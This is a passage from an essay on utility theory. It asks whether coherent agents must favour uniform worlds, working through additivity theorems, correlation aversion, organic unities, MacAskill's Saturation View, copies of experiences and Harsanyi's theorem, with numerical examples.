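Regions can also affect each other in a way that favours sameness. Suppose two provinces each choose a railway gauge. Gauge A suits the first province and gauge B suits the second, and a gauge is again worth 0.5 where it suits and 0.4 where it doesn't. If nothing else mattered, giving each province the gauge that suits it (AB) would be best, with a total value of 1. But trains can cross the border only if the gauges match, and this is worth another 0.3, so AA and BB are worth 1.2 each. The best world is uniform because each province's best choice is to match the other's. We therefore can't tell whether an agent will want more variety or less just from learning that its regions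 are not independent.

An agent can also give variety some weight and still make a uniform world. Suppose the additive agent, which values A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, adds a bonus of 0.05 for any mixed world. AB is then worth 0.95, which is less than AA's 1. A is still the better choice whatever the other region holds, so the agent satisfies all three assumptions. It ranks a mixed world first only if the bonus is more than 0.1, the value lost by replacing one A with B.

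### Additivity is stronger than the proof needs

Additivity is the assumption that a world's utility is a sum of one term for each region. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best outcome to be uniform, although people often state the case for uniform worlds in terms of it. It isn't sufficient because the agent with the two crops adds up the utilities of its regions and still wants a mixed world.

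Fishburn gives an example of a ranking with independent regions that no sum can reproduce. Suppose the first region holds *x* units of a good thing, the second holds *y*, and the agent ranks worlds by *xy* + *x*<sup>*y*</sup>. More is always better in either region. The world (2, 1) ties with (1, 3), since both score 4, and (1, 5) ties with (3, 1), since both score 6. If some sum gave the same ranking, each tie would give an equation between two sums. Adding the two equations and canceling the terms that appear on both sides would make (2, 5) tie with (3, 3). But (2, 5) scores 42 and (3, 3) scores 36. If each region can hold any number from 1 to 5, the best world is still (5, 5), which is uniform.

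A general test for whether a sum could reproduce an agent's ranking compares two equally long lists of worlds in which each region holds the same patterns the same number of times. AA and BB form one such list, and AB and BA the other. Any sum gives both lists the same total, so if we pair off the worlds, the second list can't have the better world in every pair. The variety-valuing agent fails this test because it prefers AB to AA and BA to BB. Its ranking of the four worlds is therefore not additive, even if we keep only the order of its utilities.

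Fishburn proves that this test is also sufficient when there are finitely many options. If an agent's ranking passes it for lists of every length, counting ties correctly, then some sum reproduces the ranking. Following the logicians Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, he adds that testing lists up to any fixed length is not enough for all finite sets. He also warns that additive utilities may not exist in cases where analysts would like to use them for convenience, and recommends deliberately looking for violations.

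### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) that a few short tests are enough when the options vary continuously. His theorem requires that the options in each region form a continuum, as possible areas of forest do, and that the agent's ranking has no sudden jumps as the options vary. Its other conditions depend on the number of regions.

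If there are three or more regions and each makes some difference to the agent, the ranking only needs to pass the test for lists of two worlds. Passing this test is equivalent to full separability, which applies to groups of regions as well as to single ones. Suppose an agent prefers forest to desert in regions 2 and 3 if region 1 holds a lake, but desert to forest if region 1 holds a city. Let the first list contain "lake, desert" and "city, forest", and the second "lake, forest" and "city, desert". Both lists contain the same things in the same places, but the agent prefers each world in the second list to its partner in the first, so the ranking fails the test. Any violation of separability leads to a pair of lists like this.

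For three or more regions, full separability and continuity together imply that a sum of terms, one for each region, reproduces the ranking. These terms are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each. Any other change would alter the trade-offs between regions.

With two regions, the only groups to consider are the single regions, and separability is not enough to make a ranking additive. Fishburn's formula *xy* + *x*<sup>*y*</sup> gives a separable ranking that isn't additive, even if *x* and *y* can take any value from 1 to 5. Debreu therefore requires that a ranking of two-region worlds pass the test for lists of three. Fishburn's example fails it. The worlds (2, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) contain the same numbers in each region as (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 5). But (2, 1) is tied with (1, 3) and (1, 5) is tied with (3, 1), while (3, 3) is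 not tied with (2, 5).

For two regions, we can draw a graph with the amount in one region along each axis and curves joining the worlds that the agent likes equally well. A sum reproduces the ranking if we can stretch or squeeze the two axes so that all these curves become parallel straight lines. The condition on lists of three ensures that we can do this. With a third region, we can measure changes in the first two against changes in the third. Fishburn's proofs use such comparisons to derive the condition on lists of three from the condition on lists of two.

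The uniformity proof requires only that single regions are independent, so even with many regions it applies to agents that Debreu's theorem does not cover. Suppose three regions contain amounts *x*, *y* and *z* of forest, each between 1 and 2, and an agent has the utility *xy* + *z*. The agent prefers more forest in every region, so its best world has 2 in each. But how much *z* it would give up for more *x* depends on *y*, so the ranking is not separable for groups of regions, and no sum of single-region utilities represents it.

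### Fishburn's theorem about lotteries

Debreu's conditions are about the ranking of sure outcomes, and agents that share this ranking can still rank lotteries differently. The corresponding condition for lotteries is *additive independence*. An agent satisfies it if it is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each region the same probabilities over that region's outcomes, however the regions are correlated. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) proves that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is additive if this condition holds. The converse is also true, since the expected value of a sum depends only on the probabilities within each region.

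The proof for two regions takes only a few lines. Let *x* be anything that could fill the first region and *y* anything that could fill the second. Compare a coin toss between *xy* and BB with a coin toss between *x*B and B*y*. Under either toss, the first region has an even chance of holding *x* or B, and the second has an even chance of holding *y* or B. An agent that satisfies additive independence is therefore indifferent between the tosses, which means that

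*u*(*xy*) + *u*(BB) = *u*(*x*B) + *u*(B*y*), and so *u*(*xy*) = *u*(*x*B) + [*u*(B*y*) − *u*(BB)].

The first term on the right depends only on what is in the first region, and the bracketed expression depends only on what is in the second. With more regions, repeating this step separates them one at a time.

Fishburn's theorem requires every combination of options to be possible, but it doesn't require a continuum of options or at least three regions. Fifty-fifty lotteries are enough to test its condition, though they generally aren't when some combinations are impossible.

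If *x* and *y* are both A, the test is the earlier choice between a coin toss that gives AA or BB and one that gives AB or BA. The additive agent passes this test and the variety-valuing agent fails it.

Fishburn doubted that people satisfy the condition when the regions are alike. In his example, one lottery gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in each of two years or $100,000 in each. The other gives an even chance of earning $5,000 and then $100,000, or the reverse. Each year's income has the same probabilities in both lotteries, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second. He thought the condition might be more reasonable for factors of different kinds.

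### Aversion to correlated risk

Someone may prefer Fishburn's second lottery just to avoid two bad years, rather than because they want a varied income. If they could choose any income for certain, they would surely take $100,000 in both years.

The same can happen in the two-region world. Suppose an agent adds the values of the two regions, like the additive agent, but its utility is the square root of the total. The table compares it with an agent whose utility is the square of the total and with the two earlier agents.

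| Agent | AA | AB or BA | BB | Toss between AA and BB | Toss between AB and BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square root of the total | 1 | 0.9487 | 0.8944 | 0.9472 | 0.9487 |
| Square of the total | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Variety-valuing | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Like the variety-valuing agent, the square-root agent prefers the toss between the mixed worlds, AB and BA, but it ranks AA first. It prefers that toss because the total is certain to be 0.9, whereas a toss between AA and BB might leave it with 0.8. The agent that squares the total also ranks AA first, but it likes this risk and so prefers the toss between the uniform worlds.

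Economists call the square-root agent's attitude *correlation aversion*. Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, define it for lotteries whose outcomes consist of two amounts. The correlation increases when a little probability shifts from outcomes where one amount is high and the other low to outcomes where both are high or both are low, while each amount keeps the same probabilities as before. An agent is correlation-averse if such shifts lower its expected utility. Epstein and Tanny show that this is true of an agent whose utility is a concave function of a weighted sum of the two amounts, with positive weights. Concave means that each further unit of the sum adds less utility than the one before. They also show that increasing the correlation always makes the weighted sum more variable, so an agent that dislikes risk in the total has a reason to dislike correlation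 between its parts.

The economist Scott Richard had already defined the same attitude in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975), where he called it multivariate risk aversion. He pointed out that agents with additive utility functions don't have it. This agrees with Fishburn's theorem, since an additive agent ignores correlation.

In the two-region world, an agent that ranks both mixed worlds equally, and above both uniform ones, must prefer the toss between the mixed worlds to the toss between the uniform ones. But an agent can have that preference without ranking the worlds this way, as the square-root agent does. To find out whether an agent values variety, we have to offer it a choice between AA for certain and AB for certain.

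Sometimes we can't tell even from a complete record of an agent's choices whether it dislikes risk or has a slight taste for variety. If the additive agent gets a bonus of about 0.0028 for a mixed world, its utilities become 1 for AA, 0.9028 for AB and BA, and 0.8 for BB. Apart from rounding, these are the square-root agent's utilities on a different scale, so the two agents make the same choices between all lotteries over these four worlds. To tell them apart, we would have to offer them more kinds of world. But both would make AA, so the difference doesn't affect whether they choose a uniform world.

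### The multiplicative form

Additive independence is a strong assumption when analysts need a utility function for several attributes of a large project, such as cost, safety and noise. Ralph Keeney worked out a weaker one in the early 1970s. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971), he studied agents whose attitude to risk in one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The more general condition is *utility independence*, which holds for an attribute if the agent's preferences between lotteries over it don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. An agent can satisfy this condition and still care how the attributes are correlated.

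If every group of attributes is utility independent of the others, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. Keeney and Howard Raiffa made this result widely known in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). For two regions, the formula is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k* *k*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ run from 0 for the worst option in a region to 1 for the best, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive weights between 0 and 1, and *k* determines how the regions interact. If *k* is zero, the formula is a sum. Otherwise we can write it as a product, 1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂), and with more regions there is one more factor for each.

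Analysts don't have to check every group of attributes. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives sufficient conditions with only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption involves either trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over a single attribute, so analysts can ask a client about it. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about developing Mexico City's airport.

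Suppose A is the best option in both regions and B the worst, and both weights are 0.6. For AA to have a utility of 1, *k* must be about −0.56. AB and BA each have a utility of 0.6, and BB has a utility of 0. A coin toss between AB and BA is worth 0.6, against 0.5 for a coin toss between AA and BB, so the agent is correlation-averse. One good region partly makes up for the lack of another. If both weights are 0.4, *k* is 1.25, the mixed worlds are worth 0.4, and the agent prefers the toss between AA and BB. Richard found that, of the three separable forms he considered, only the multiplicative one with negative interaction has multivariate risk aversion. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later extended his results to utility functions that need not be smooth or otherwise well behaved.

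AA is best in both examples. More generally, an agent with a multiplicative utility function wants a uniform world, just as an additive agent does, if the regions have the same options and the same ranking, and filling one doesn't restrict another. This is because *k* is always greater than −1, so each factor in the product stays positive and improving one region always improves the whole. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ranking of sure outcomes is additive. The variety-valuing agent can't have a multiplicative utility function, because whether it prefers A or B in one region depends on what the other region holds.

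The question of uniformity doesn't arise when the attributes are an airport's cost and noise, because the two can't take the same value. Results about attributes also apply to worlds divided into regions, with each region treated as an attribute. But it is an extra assumption that the same ranking of possible contents applies in every region, and most of this literature has no reason to make it.

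### Regions and their neighbours

Fishburn extended his theorem to utility functions that are sums of terms for overlapping groups of regions. For three regions in a row, the utility of a world might be one term for the first and second regions plus another for the second and third. An agent has a utility function of this kind if and only if it is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probabilities for the first pair of regions and the same probabilities for the second pair.

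Suppose one agent gives a world a point for each pair of neighbouring regions that match, and another gives a point for each pair that differ. Both satisfy Fishburn's extended condition. The first agent's best worlds are AAA and BBB, and the second's are ABA and BAB. In a longer row, the second agent would still alternate A and B, so the world would consist of copies of the block AB. An agent that values variety only between neighbouring regions can therefore prefer a world that is uniform on a larger scale.

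## Can a utility function over whole worlds value variety?

The variety-valuing agent gives AB a utility of 1.5, which is 0.6 more than the sum of the additive agent's utilities for A and B. Moral philosophers have long discussed wholes like this. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of some wholes "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of their parts. He called a whole *organic* if its value differs from that sum.

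Moore's example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness had great value, although the object is worth little or nothing if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of other things may be worth little too. So the value of seeing something beautiful can't be the sum of the object's value and the value of awareness. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) raises the same question about a life and its days. Given Moore's principle, we shouldn't assume the simplest answer, that a life is worth the sum of its days.

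As a utility function, Moore's idea becomes

*u*(whole) = the sum of the values of the parts + the value of the whole as a whole.

For the variety-valuing agent, we can set the last term at 0.6 for the two mixed worlds and zero for the two uniform ones. Moore held that a part keeps its own value when it enters a more valuable whole. He compared denying this to concluding that each of two stones must be two because together they are two. Someone else could instead say that B itself becomes more valuable next to A. Both descriptions give AB a utility of 1.5 and lead to the same choices, so decision theory doesn't depend on which is right.

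Moore also distinguished parts from means. If we no longer needed a means to some good thing, that thing could exist without it and be worth just as much, but a valuable whole can't exist without its parts. For an agent that values variety, B is part of the valuable whole AB.

Moore's principle of organic unities doesn't favour variety. An organic whole can be worth less than the sum of its parts, and someone might admire a row of identical columns more than a row of different ones. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle, which many philosophers regard as fundamental to ethics. If Moore was wrong, an agent that prefers AB to AA may be mistaken about what is good, but it would still be coherent, because the axioms don't require an agent to be right about value.

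### The Saturation View

Moore gave no rule for calculating how much a whole is worth. William MacAskill's Saturation View, which grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is a detailed recent attempt to provide one. Forethought's April 2026 draft begins with two possible worlds of the same size. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Homogeneity contains more total welfare, but MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

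One of MacAskill's reasons is that many goods seem to matter most the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. He suggests that experiences may be similar. He calculates the value of a world as follows.

1. Every experience belongs to a *type*, which depends on its qualities, such as whether it is joyful or calm, visual or tactile, simple or complex. How good it is for the person (its welfare) is not part of its type.
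2. The types form a space, with a measure of distance that puts similar types close together.
3. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and may add some at nearby types too.
4. A *saturation function* converts the intensity at each point into *illumination*. The function always rises, but each further unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds a fixed limit.
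5. The positive value of the world is the illumination summed over the whole space of types. Bad experiences go through the same steps, and MacAskill subtracts the result.

In symbols, if *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the positive and negative intensity at a type *s*, and φ is the saturation function, the value of a world is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) [φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) − φ(*I*⁻(*s*))] d*μ*(*s*).

Here *C*(*s*) is the most value available at *s*, and *μ* measures how large each part of the space is.

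This value is a sum over *types*, but it isn't additive over regions. If two regions hold similar experiences, both add intensity at the same points, so the second region adds less value than it would if the first held different experiences.

### Nine types in a grid

MacAskill illustrates the view with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The middle type covers only experiences that are barely better or worse than nothing, and adds intensity only to its own cell. Each of the other eight spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonals, so a corner type reaches four cells and an edge type six. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

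Suppose a world has 8 units of welfare of a corner type and 6 units of an adjacent edge type. The corner type adds an intensity of 2 to each of its four cells, and the edge type adds 1 to each of its six cells, including those four. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and two have 1, so the world is worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. If the world also contains 4 units of suffering of a corner type, four cells have a negative intensity of 1, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2.

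A world with only one type of experience can light up at most six cells, and each cell's illumination stays below 1, so the world's value stays below 6. A varied world can light up all nine cells, so its value can approach 9. The table shows a world's value when all its welfare belongs to one type and when the eight outer types share it equally.

| Total welfare | One corner type | One edge type | Eight types equally |
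|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 9.6 | 2.82 | 3.69 | 4.50 |
| 96 | 3.84 | 5.65 | 8.14 |
| 960 | 3.98 | 5.96 | 8.91 |

With 20 units of welfare, the even mixture is already worth 6.04, which is more than any amount of a single type.

When there is very little welfare, the mixture is only slightly better, and a small difference in the resources each needs can reverse the ranking. Suppose an edge type produces 10 per cent more welfare than the mixture from the same resources. If there are enough resources for 0.96 units of the edge type, the monoculture is worth 0.83 and the mixture 0.79. If there are enough for 96 units, the monoculture is worth 5.65 and the mixture 8.07. The same utility function can therefore favour repetition in a small world and variety in a large one.

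MacAskill wants saturation to set in much later than in the grid. One function he suggests is φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>1/*k*</sup>. If *k* is 10, this function stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until it is halfway to its limit. He also suggests that a single type should reach only a tiny part of the space, so that a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. An agent with few resources would then simply add up welfare, and would care about variety only once it had made very many similar things.

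The preference for variety comes from diminishing returns and doesn't depend on the upper limit. If each of two unrelated types were worth the square root of its welfare, 100 units of one type would be worth 10, and 50 units of each would together be worth 14.1. But without a limit, 200 units of one type would be worth as much as that mixture. The limit ensures that some varied worlds are better than any amount of a single type.

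### Why it keeps the axioms

The Saturation View assigns each world a number, so an agent that maximizes the expected value of that number satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as the variety-valuing agent does. The diminishing returns apply to amounts of similar experience within a world, not to probabilities. Some other ways of avoiding extreme gambles, such as ignoring very small probabilities, do violate the axioms, as noted in the Forethought draft.

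The upper limit affects which gambles the agent accepts. A 96-unit monoculture of an edge type is worth 5.65, and no world in the grid is worth more than 9. An agent that could have this monoculture for certain would therefore refuse a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of any other world and a 40 per cent chance of an empty one, because the gamble's expected value is at most 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. An agent that simply added up welfare would give up the monoculture for even a one-in-a-million chance of another world, if that world were large enough.

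If worlds can be infinite, a type can have infinite intensity. Its illumination is then at the limit, so another happy life of that type adds nothing. MacAskill leans towards a version in which the extra life adds an infinitesimal amount, more than zero but less than any ordinary positive number. He uses these amounts only to break ties between worlds with the same ordinary value.

This version seems to violate continuity. Let M be a world in which every type has reached its limit, let L be the same world with one more happy life, and let N be an empty world. L is better than M, which is better than N. Continuity requires that L mixed with a small enough chance of N is still better than M. But the extra life adds only an infinitesimal gain, and any ordinary chance of N, however small, outweighs it. So the claim that the view satisfies all the axioms holds for finite worlds, and for infinite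 ones if the agent accepts that extra lives can add no value.

### What counts as a different type?

An agent that valued the number of different things in a world, and counted any difference at all, could satisfy itself with trivial changes, such as the new pixel colours in Yudkowsky's video-game level. The Saturation View handles this case by measuring the distance between experiences. Two experiences that differ only in the shade of a background object are very close together, so they add intensity in almost the same places.

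It is hard to say what the distances should be. Yudkowsky suggests in *In Praise of Boredom* that something is new, roughly, if it contains something to learn that earlier insights didn't cover. He imagines aliens with a stricter standard than ours, who might look at one day of one human life and see no need to look at the rest. In the comments, one reader points out that some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

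MacAskill leaves open whether the distance between types corresponds to an independent fact about similarity. One option he offers is to choose the distances that best fit our judgments about which variety is worth having. This makes the theory flexible, but we then can't use it to learn which differences matter, since we need to decide that first. Any choice of distances produces a utility function, so the choice doesn't affect coherence.

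The view's implications also depend on what we sort into types. If we sort whole lives, the view implies that we should help people with very unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people are worse off and would gain more. Partly for this reason, MacAskill leans towards sorting experiences and similar events within a life.

One reader of the Forethought draft worried that the view would favour inequality, because a single rich tycoon would be something new in a world full of people with medium-good lives. MacAskill replied that welfare isn't part of a type, so making one person better off doesn't add variety unless it also changes what that person's life is like. He accepts that an unequal world can be better than an equal one if it is more varied.

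### Repetition on a larger scale

A world can be varied on one scale and repetitive on another. On the Saturation View, a world's value depends on how much there is of each type of experience, not on how the experiences are arranged. Suppose a planet contains one experience of each of the eight outer types in the grid, all with the same welfare. A million exact copies of this planet have the same value as a million different planets that together contain the same experiences. An agent with this utility function could fill the universe with copies of one planet and lose no value, as long as that planet covered the whole space of types.

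A reader of MacAskill's replies to comments on the Forethought draft suggests that copying an improved version of the Earth over and over might be fine. To this reader, it doesn't seem nearly as bad as copying a single happy person. Someone who disagrees could also value variety among whole planets, by placing possible planets in a space of types, but they would then face the same question about copies of a galaxy.

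Whether something seems repetitive can also depend on how closely one looks. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes a hypothetical conscious chess program that enjoys a different game every time, until it learns to watch its own code and sees the same few steps running over and over. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding how intelligence works would spoil all novelty for him in the same way. He answers that we shouldn't get bored with repetition in our most basic or most general activities.

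Some repetition is unavoidable when there are more regions than types. If each of a thousand regions holds one of eight types, some type must fill at least 125 of them. An agent that values variety can still care about how evenly it uses the types and how close together the copies are.

### Varied harms and cheap suffering

The view is harder to accept when experiences are bad. MacAskill imagines a *Diverse Hell*, in which a huge number of people each suffer a different kind of torture, and a *Uniform Hell*, in which the same number are exact copies of the worst-off person in the first. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, Diverse Hell can be worse than Uniform Hell. In the grid, 96 units of suffering subtract 8.14 from the world's utility if they are spread equally across the eight types and 5.65 if they all belong to one edge type, so an agent that could not prevent the suffering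 would try to make it uniform.

MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that varied tortures are worse. In his replies to readers of the Forethought draft, he says that anyone who doesn't share it can treat all bad experiences as a single type. Variety would then make no difference to how bad a world is.

A more serious problem is what he calls *cheap suffering*. Suppose a world in the grid has no good experiences and already contains 6,000 units of suffering of one edge type. This gives six cells a negative intensity of 1,000 each and makes the world worth −5.994. Another 6,000 units would lower its value by only 0.003, to −5.997. Adding one life of the middle type with a welfare of 0.005, which is barely worth living, would put a good experience in a cell that had none and raise the world's value by almost 0.005. The world is therefore better overall with both additions than with neither.

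In the Forethought draft, MacAskill calls the problem of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. If saturation sets in late enough, further suffering counts for little only when there are already astronomical numbers of near-copies, and he suggests that our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. But late saturation only raises the amount of suffering needed before the problem arises. Treating all suffering as one type would widen the problem if there were still a limit on how bad a world could be, because even a completely new kind of torture would make little difference to a world that already contained enough suffering of other kinds.

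He also argues that something similar is true of any view that limits how bad a world can be and maximizes expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. One option creates a single barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is great enough, the trillion lives hardly lower the value of the world, so the option has a positive expected value.

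One could keep additional suffering from counting for less and less by letting bad experiences add up without limit while good ones saturate. But then a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of the best possible world. MacAskill also considers a limit on badness that is much larger than the limit on goodness. Some amount of varied suffering would then be too bad for any amount of happiness to make up for.

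These are objections to a particular theory of value. So are the complaints that nobody benefits from the added variety and that distant lives shouldn't affect the value of new ones. An agent that accepted all these consequences would still satisfy the axioms in a finite world.

### Do exact duplicates add anything?

A simpler way to value variety is to say that an exact copy of an experience adds nothing. This follows from a view that Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls *Unification*, which holds that two brains in exactly the same state have only one experience. He calls the view that they have two *Duplication*.

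He defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, so on hedonistic grounds there would be nothing wrong with it. Your brain might also stop producing experiences tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain had already gone through. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nothing we did could create any pain or pleasure.

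Someone might reply that there is no clear fact about how many copies of an experience exist. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes this as the argument for the "Ignore-Copies view". Bostrom tests the idea by imagining a computer that runs a conscious mind, then inserting a layer of insulation through the middle of every wire and component. Before this, current could cross from one half of a wire to the other if something blocked its path. Afterwards, the two halves can compute independently, and Bostrom says one stream of experience then becomes two. He also argues that some intermediate cases can contain a fractional number of experiences, so counting copies may be difficult but still meaningful.

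Even if there are two experiences, the second may be worth less than the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Wei Dai asks us to imagine living in one of 100 identical simulations run by an organization that is short of money. It can keep one copy for certain, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Wei Dai prefers keeping one for certain and expects that most people would too. But if each copy has the same value, both options are worth one copy on average.

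This preference doesn't show that duplicates are worthless, because any utility function with diminishing returns to copies favours A. If *n* copies are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.01. If all copies after the first are worth nothing, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.01.

A comment on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* suggests a case that separates these views. Suppose someone else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. If duplicates are worthless, A and B are now equally good, and so is option C, which is to switch off all 100 and spend the money on fun. With *n*/(*n* + 1), A still adds about three times as much as B, and C adds nothing. The commenter finds it reasonable to be indifferent between A and B, but still prefers both to C. That ranking fits the view that every copy counts equally and is hard to reconcile with the view that duplicates add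 nothing.

MacAskill considered basing the Saturation View on Unification and decided against it. Under Unification, exact copies of a life add nothing but slightly altered copies have their full value, so the best world is a vast number of lives that differ only in trivial details, such as the colour of something in the background. This is close to the monoculture he wanted to avoid. He tells readers of the Forethought draft that, on his own view, an exact copy and a slightly altered one each add almost as much as the original, and both add less and less as their numbers grow.

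### Simple values and varied worlds

Wei Dai has argued that the complexity of values and the complexity of outcomes don't have to go together, so simple values need not lead to a uniform world, or complex values to a varied one. Arbital measures the complexity of an agent's values by how much data its utility function has to contain. Its article gives an example in which simple values do lead to a uniform world. The agent cares only about happiness, and its best outcome is a "large number of brains set to maximum happiness".

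A simple utility function can rank varied worlds above every uniform one. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of different patterns in the world. If there are ten possible patterns and ten regions that each hold one pattern, the agent's best worlds contain each pattern exactly once. There are 3,628,800 such worlds.

A varied world can be simple, though. With finitely many possible worlds, a computer program could go through them in a fixed order, calculate the utility of each and print the first one with the highest utility. So if the utility function and the set of possible worlds both have short descriptions, at least one of the best worlds has a short description too. In this example, it might be "all ten patterns in order".

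A complex utility function can also have a uniform optimum. Suppose an agent assigns a different arbitrary value to each of a million patterns, and scores a world by adding up the values of the patterns in its regions. It takes a million numbers to describe what this agent wants, but its best world repeats the highest-valued pattern in every region.

Wei Dai suggests that human values might lead to a fairly simple future in a similar way. Most of our wants may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that keep growing would determine how almost all the remaining resources are used. Suppose an agent has a million regions and 200 wants. For 199 of these, *n* regions are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), and for the last, each region is worth 0.01. The ninth region for any of the 199 wants adds 0.011 and the tenth adds 0.009, so the agent gives each of them nine regions. That uses 1,791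 regions, and the other 998,209 go to the last want.

This result depends on the agent adding the values of its wants. If it multiplied them instead, it would give each of the 199 wants about 900 regions, or 18 per cent of the world in total.

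## Should the value of one region be independent of the rest?

Many philosophers and economists think that value is separable between people. On this view, if some people's lives would be the same under either of two options, those lives should not affect which option is better. If this is right, variety between lives has no value of its own, and an agent that values it for its own sake is making a moral mistake even though its preferences satisfy every axiom.

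### From a varied world to a uniform one in two steps

MacAskill ranks Variety, a world of very different good lives, above Homogeneity, a world in which everyone is a copy of Variety's best-off person. But his Forethought draft shows that two popular principles imply that Homogeneity is better.

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for someone and worse for no one, then the first world is better.
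- *Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

In Variety\*, everyone from Variety keeps their own kind of life, but their welfare is raised to that of the best-off person. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety. Homogeneity replaces everyone in Variety\* with a copy of the person who was best off in Variety. It has the same number of people at the same level of welfare as Variety\*, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

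Someone who values variety can accept the first step and reject the second. Suppose that eight people each have a different one of the eight outer types of experience in the Saturation View's three-by-three grid. One person, whose type is on an edge rather than in a corner, has a welfare of 1.2, and the other seven have 1.1. This world is worth 4.33. Raising everyone to 1.2 increases its value to 4.50. Then replacing all eight people with copies of the one on the edge lowers it to 3.69, although total welfare stays at 9.6.

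MacAskill therefore limits Anonymity to worlds that have the same distribution of types as well as of welfare. He also limits Pareto to changes that leave everyone's type unchanged. Without this second limit, Pareto alone could sometimes lead to uniformity. Suppose each region in the two-region world is a person whose welfare is 0.5 with A and 0.4 with B. Moving from AB to AA benefits the second person and harms nobody, so unrestricted Pareto implies that AA is better.

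Any theory that judges worlds only by how many people have each level of welfare also can't rank Variety first, because Homogeneity has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality. MacAskill still thinks that a world's value might depend only on facts about the people in it, but he denies that their welfare levels are the only facts that matter.

### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem can look like a proof that coherence leads to additivity. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the ranking for society as a whole, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody,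 all the weights are positive.

For two people, if every combination of their utilities is possible, the proof starts like Fishburn's proof about regions. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be society's utility when the first person's utility is *a* and the second's is *b*, and set *W*(0, 0) to zero. Each person has the same expected utility under a coin toss between (*a*, *b*) and (0, 0) as under one between (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*). Both people are indifferent, so society is too, and

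*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).

Both people are again indifferent between (*pa*, 0) for certain and a gamble that gives (*a*, 0) with probability *p* and (0, 0) otherwise, so *W*(*pa*, 0) = *p* × *W*(*a*, 0). The first term is therefore proportional to the first person's utility. The same argument works for the second person, so *W* is a weighted sum of their utilities.

Fishburn assumed that the agent ignores correlations between regions. In Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition implies that society ignores correlations between people's utilities. Coherence alone doesn't require an agent to ignore correlations. A social planner with the variety-valuing agent's utilities is coherent, but it prefers AB to AA even though AA is better for the second person and no worse for the first.

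A planner can also reject Harsanyi's sum without valuing variety. Suppose the planner's utility is the square root of total welfare. This planner respects Pareto for outcomes that are certain, and ranks AA first. But it prefers a coin toss between AB and BA to one between AA and BB, although each person has an even chance of 0.5 or 0.4 in both tosses and so is indifferent between them. Harsanyi's theorem applies Pareto to lotteries, which rules out this planner. MacAskill's two-step argument applies Pareto only to outcomes that are certain, so it needs no assumptions about risk.

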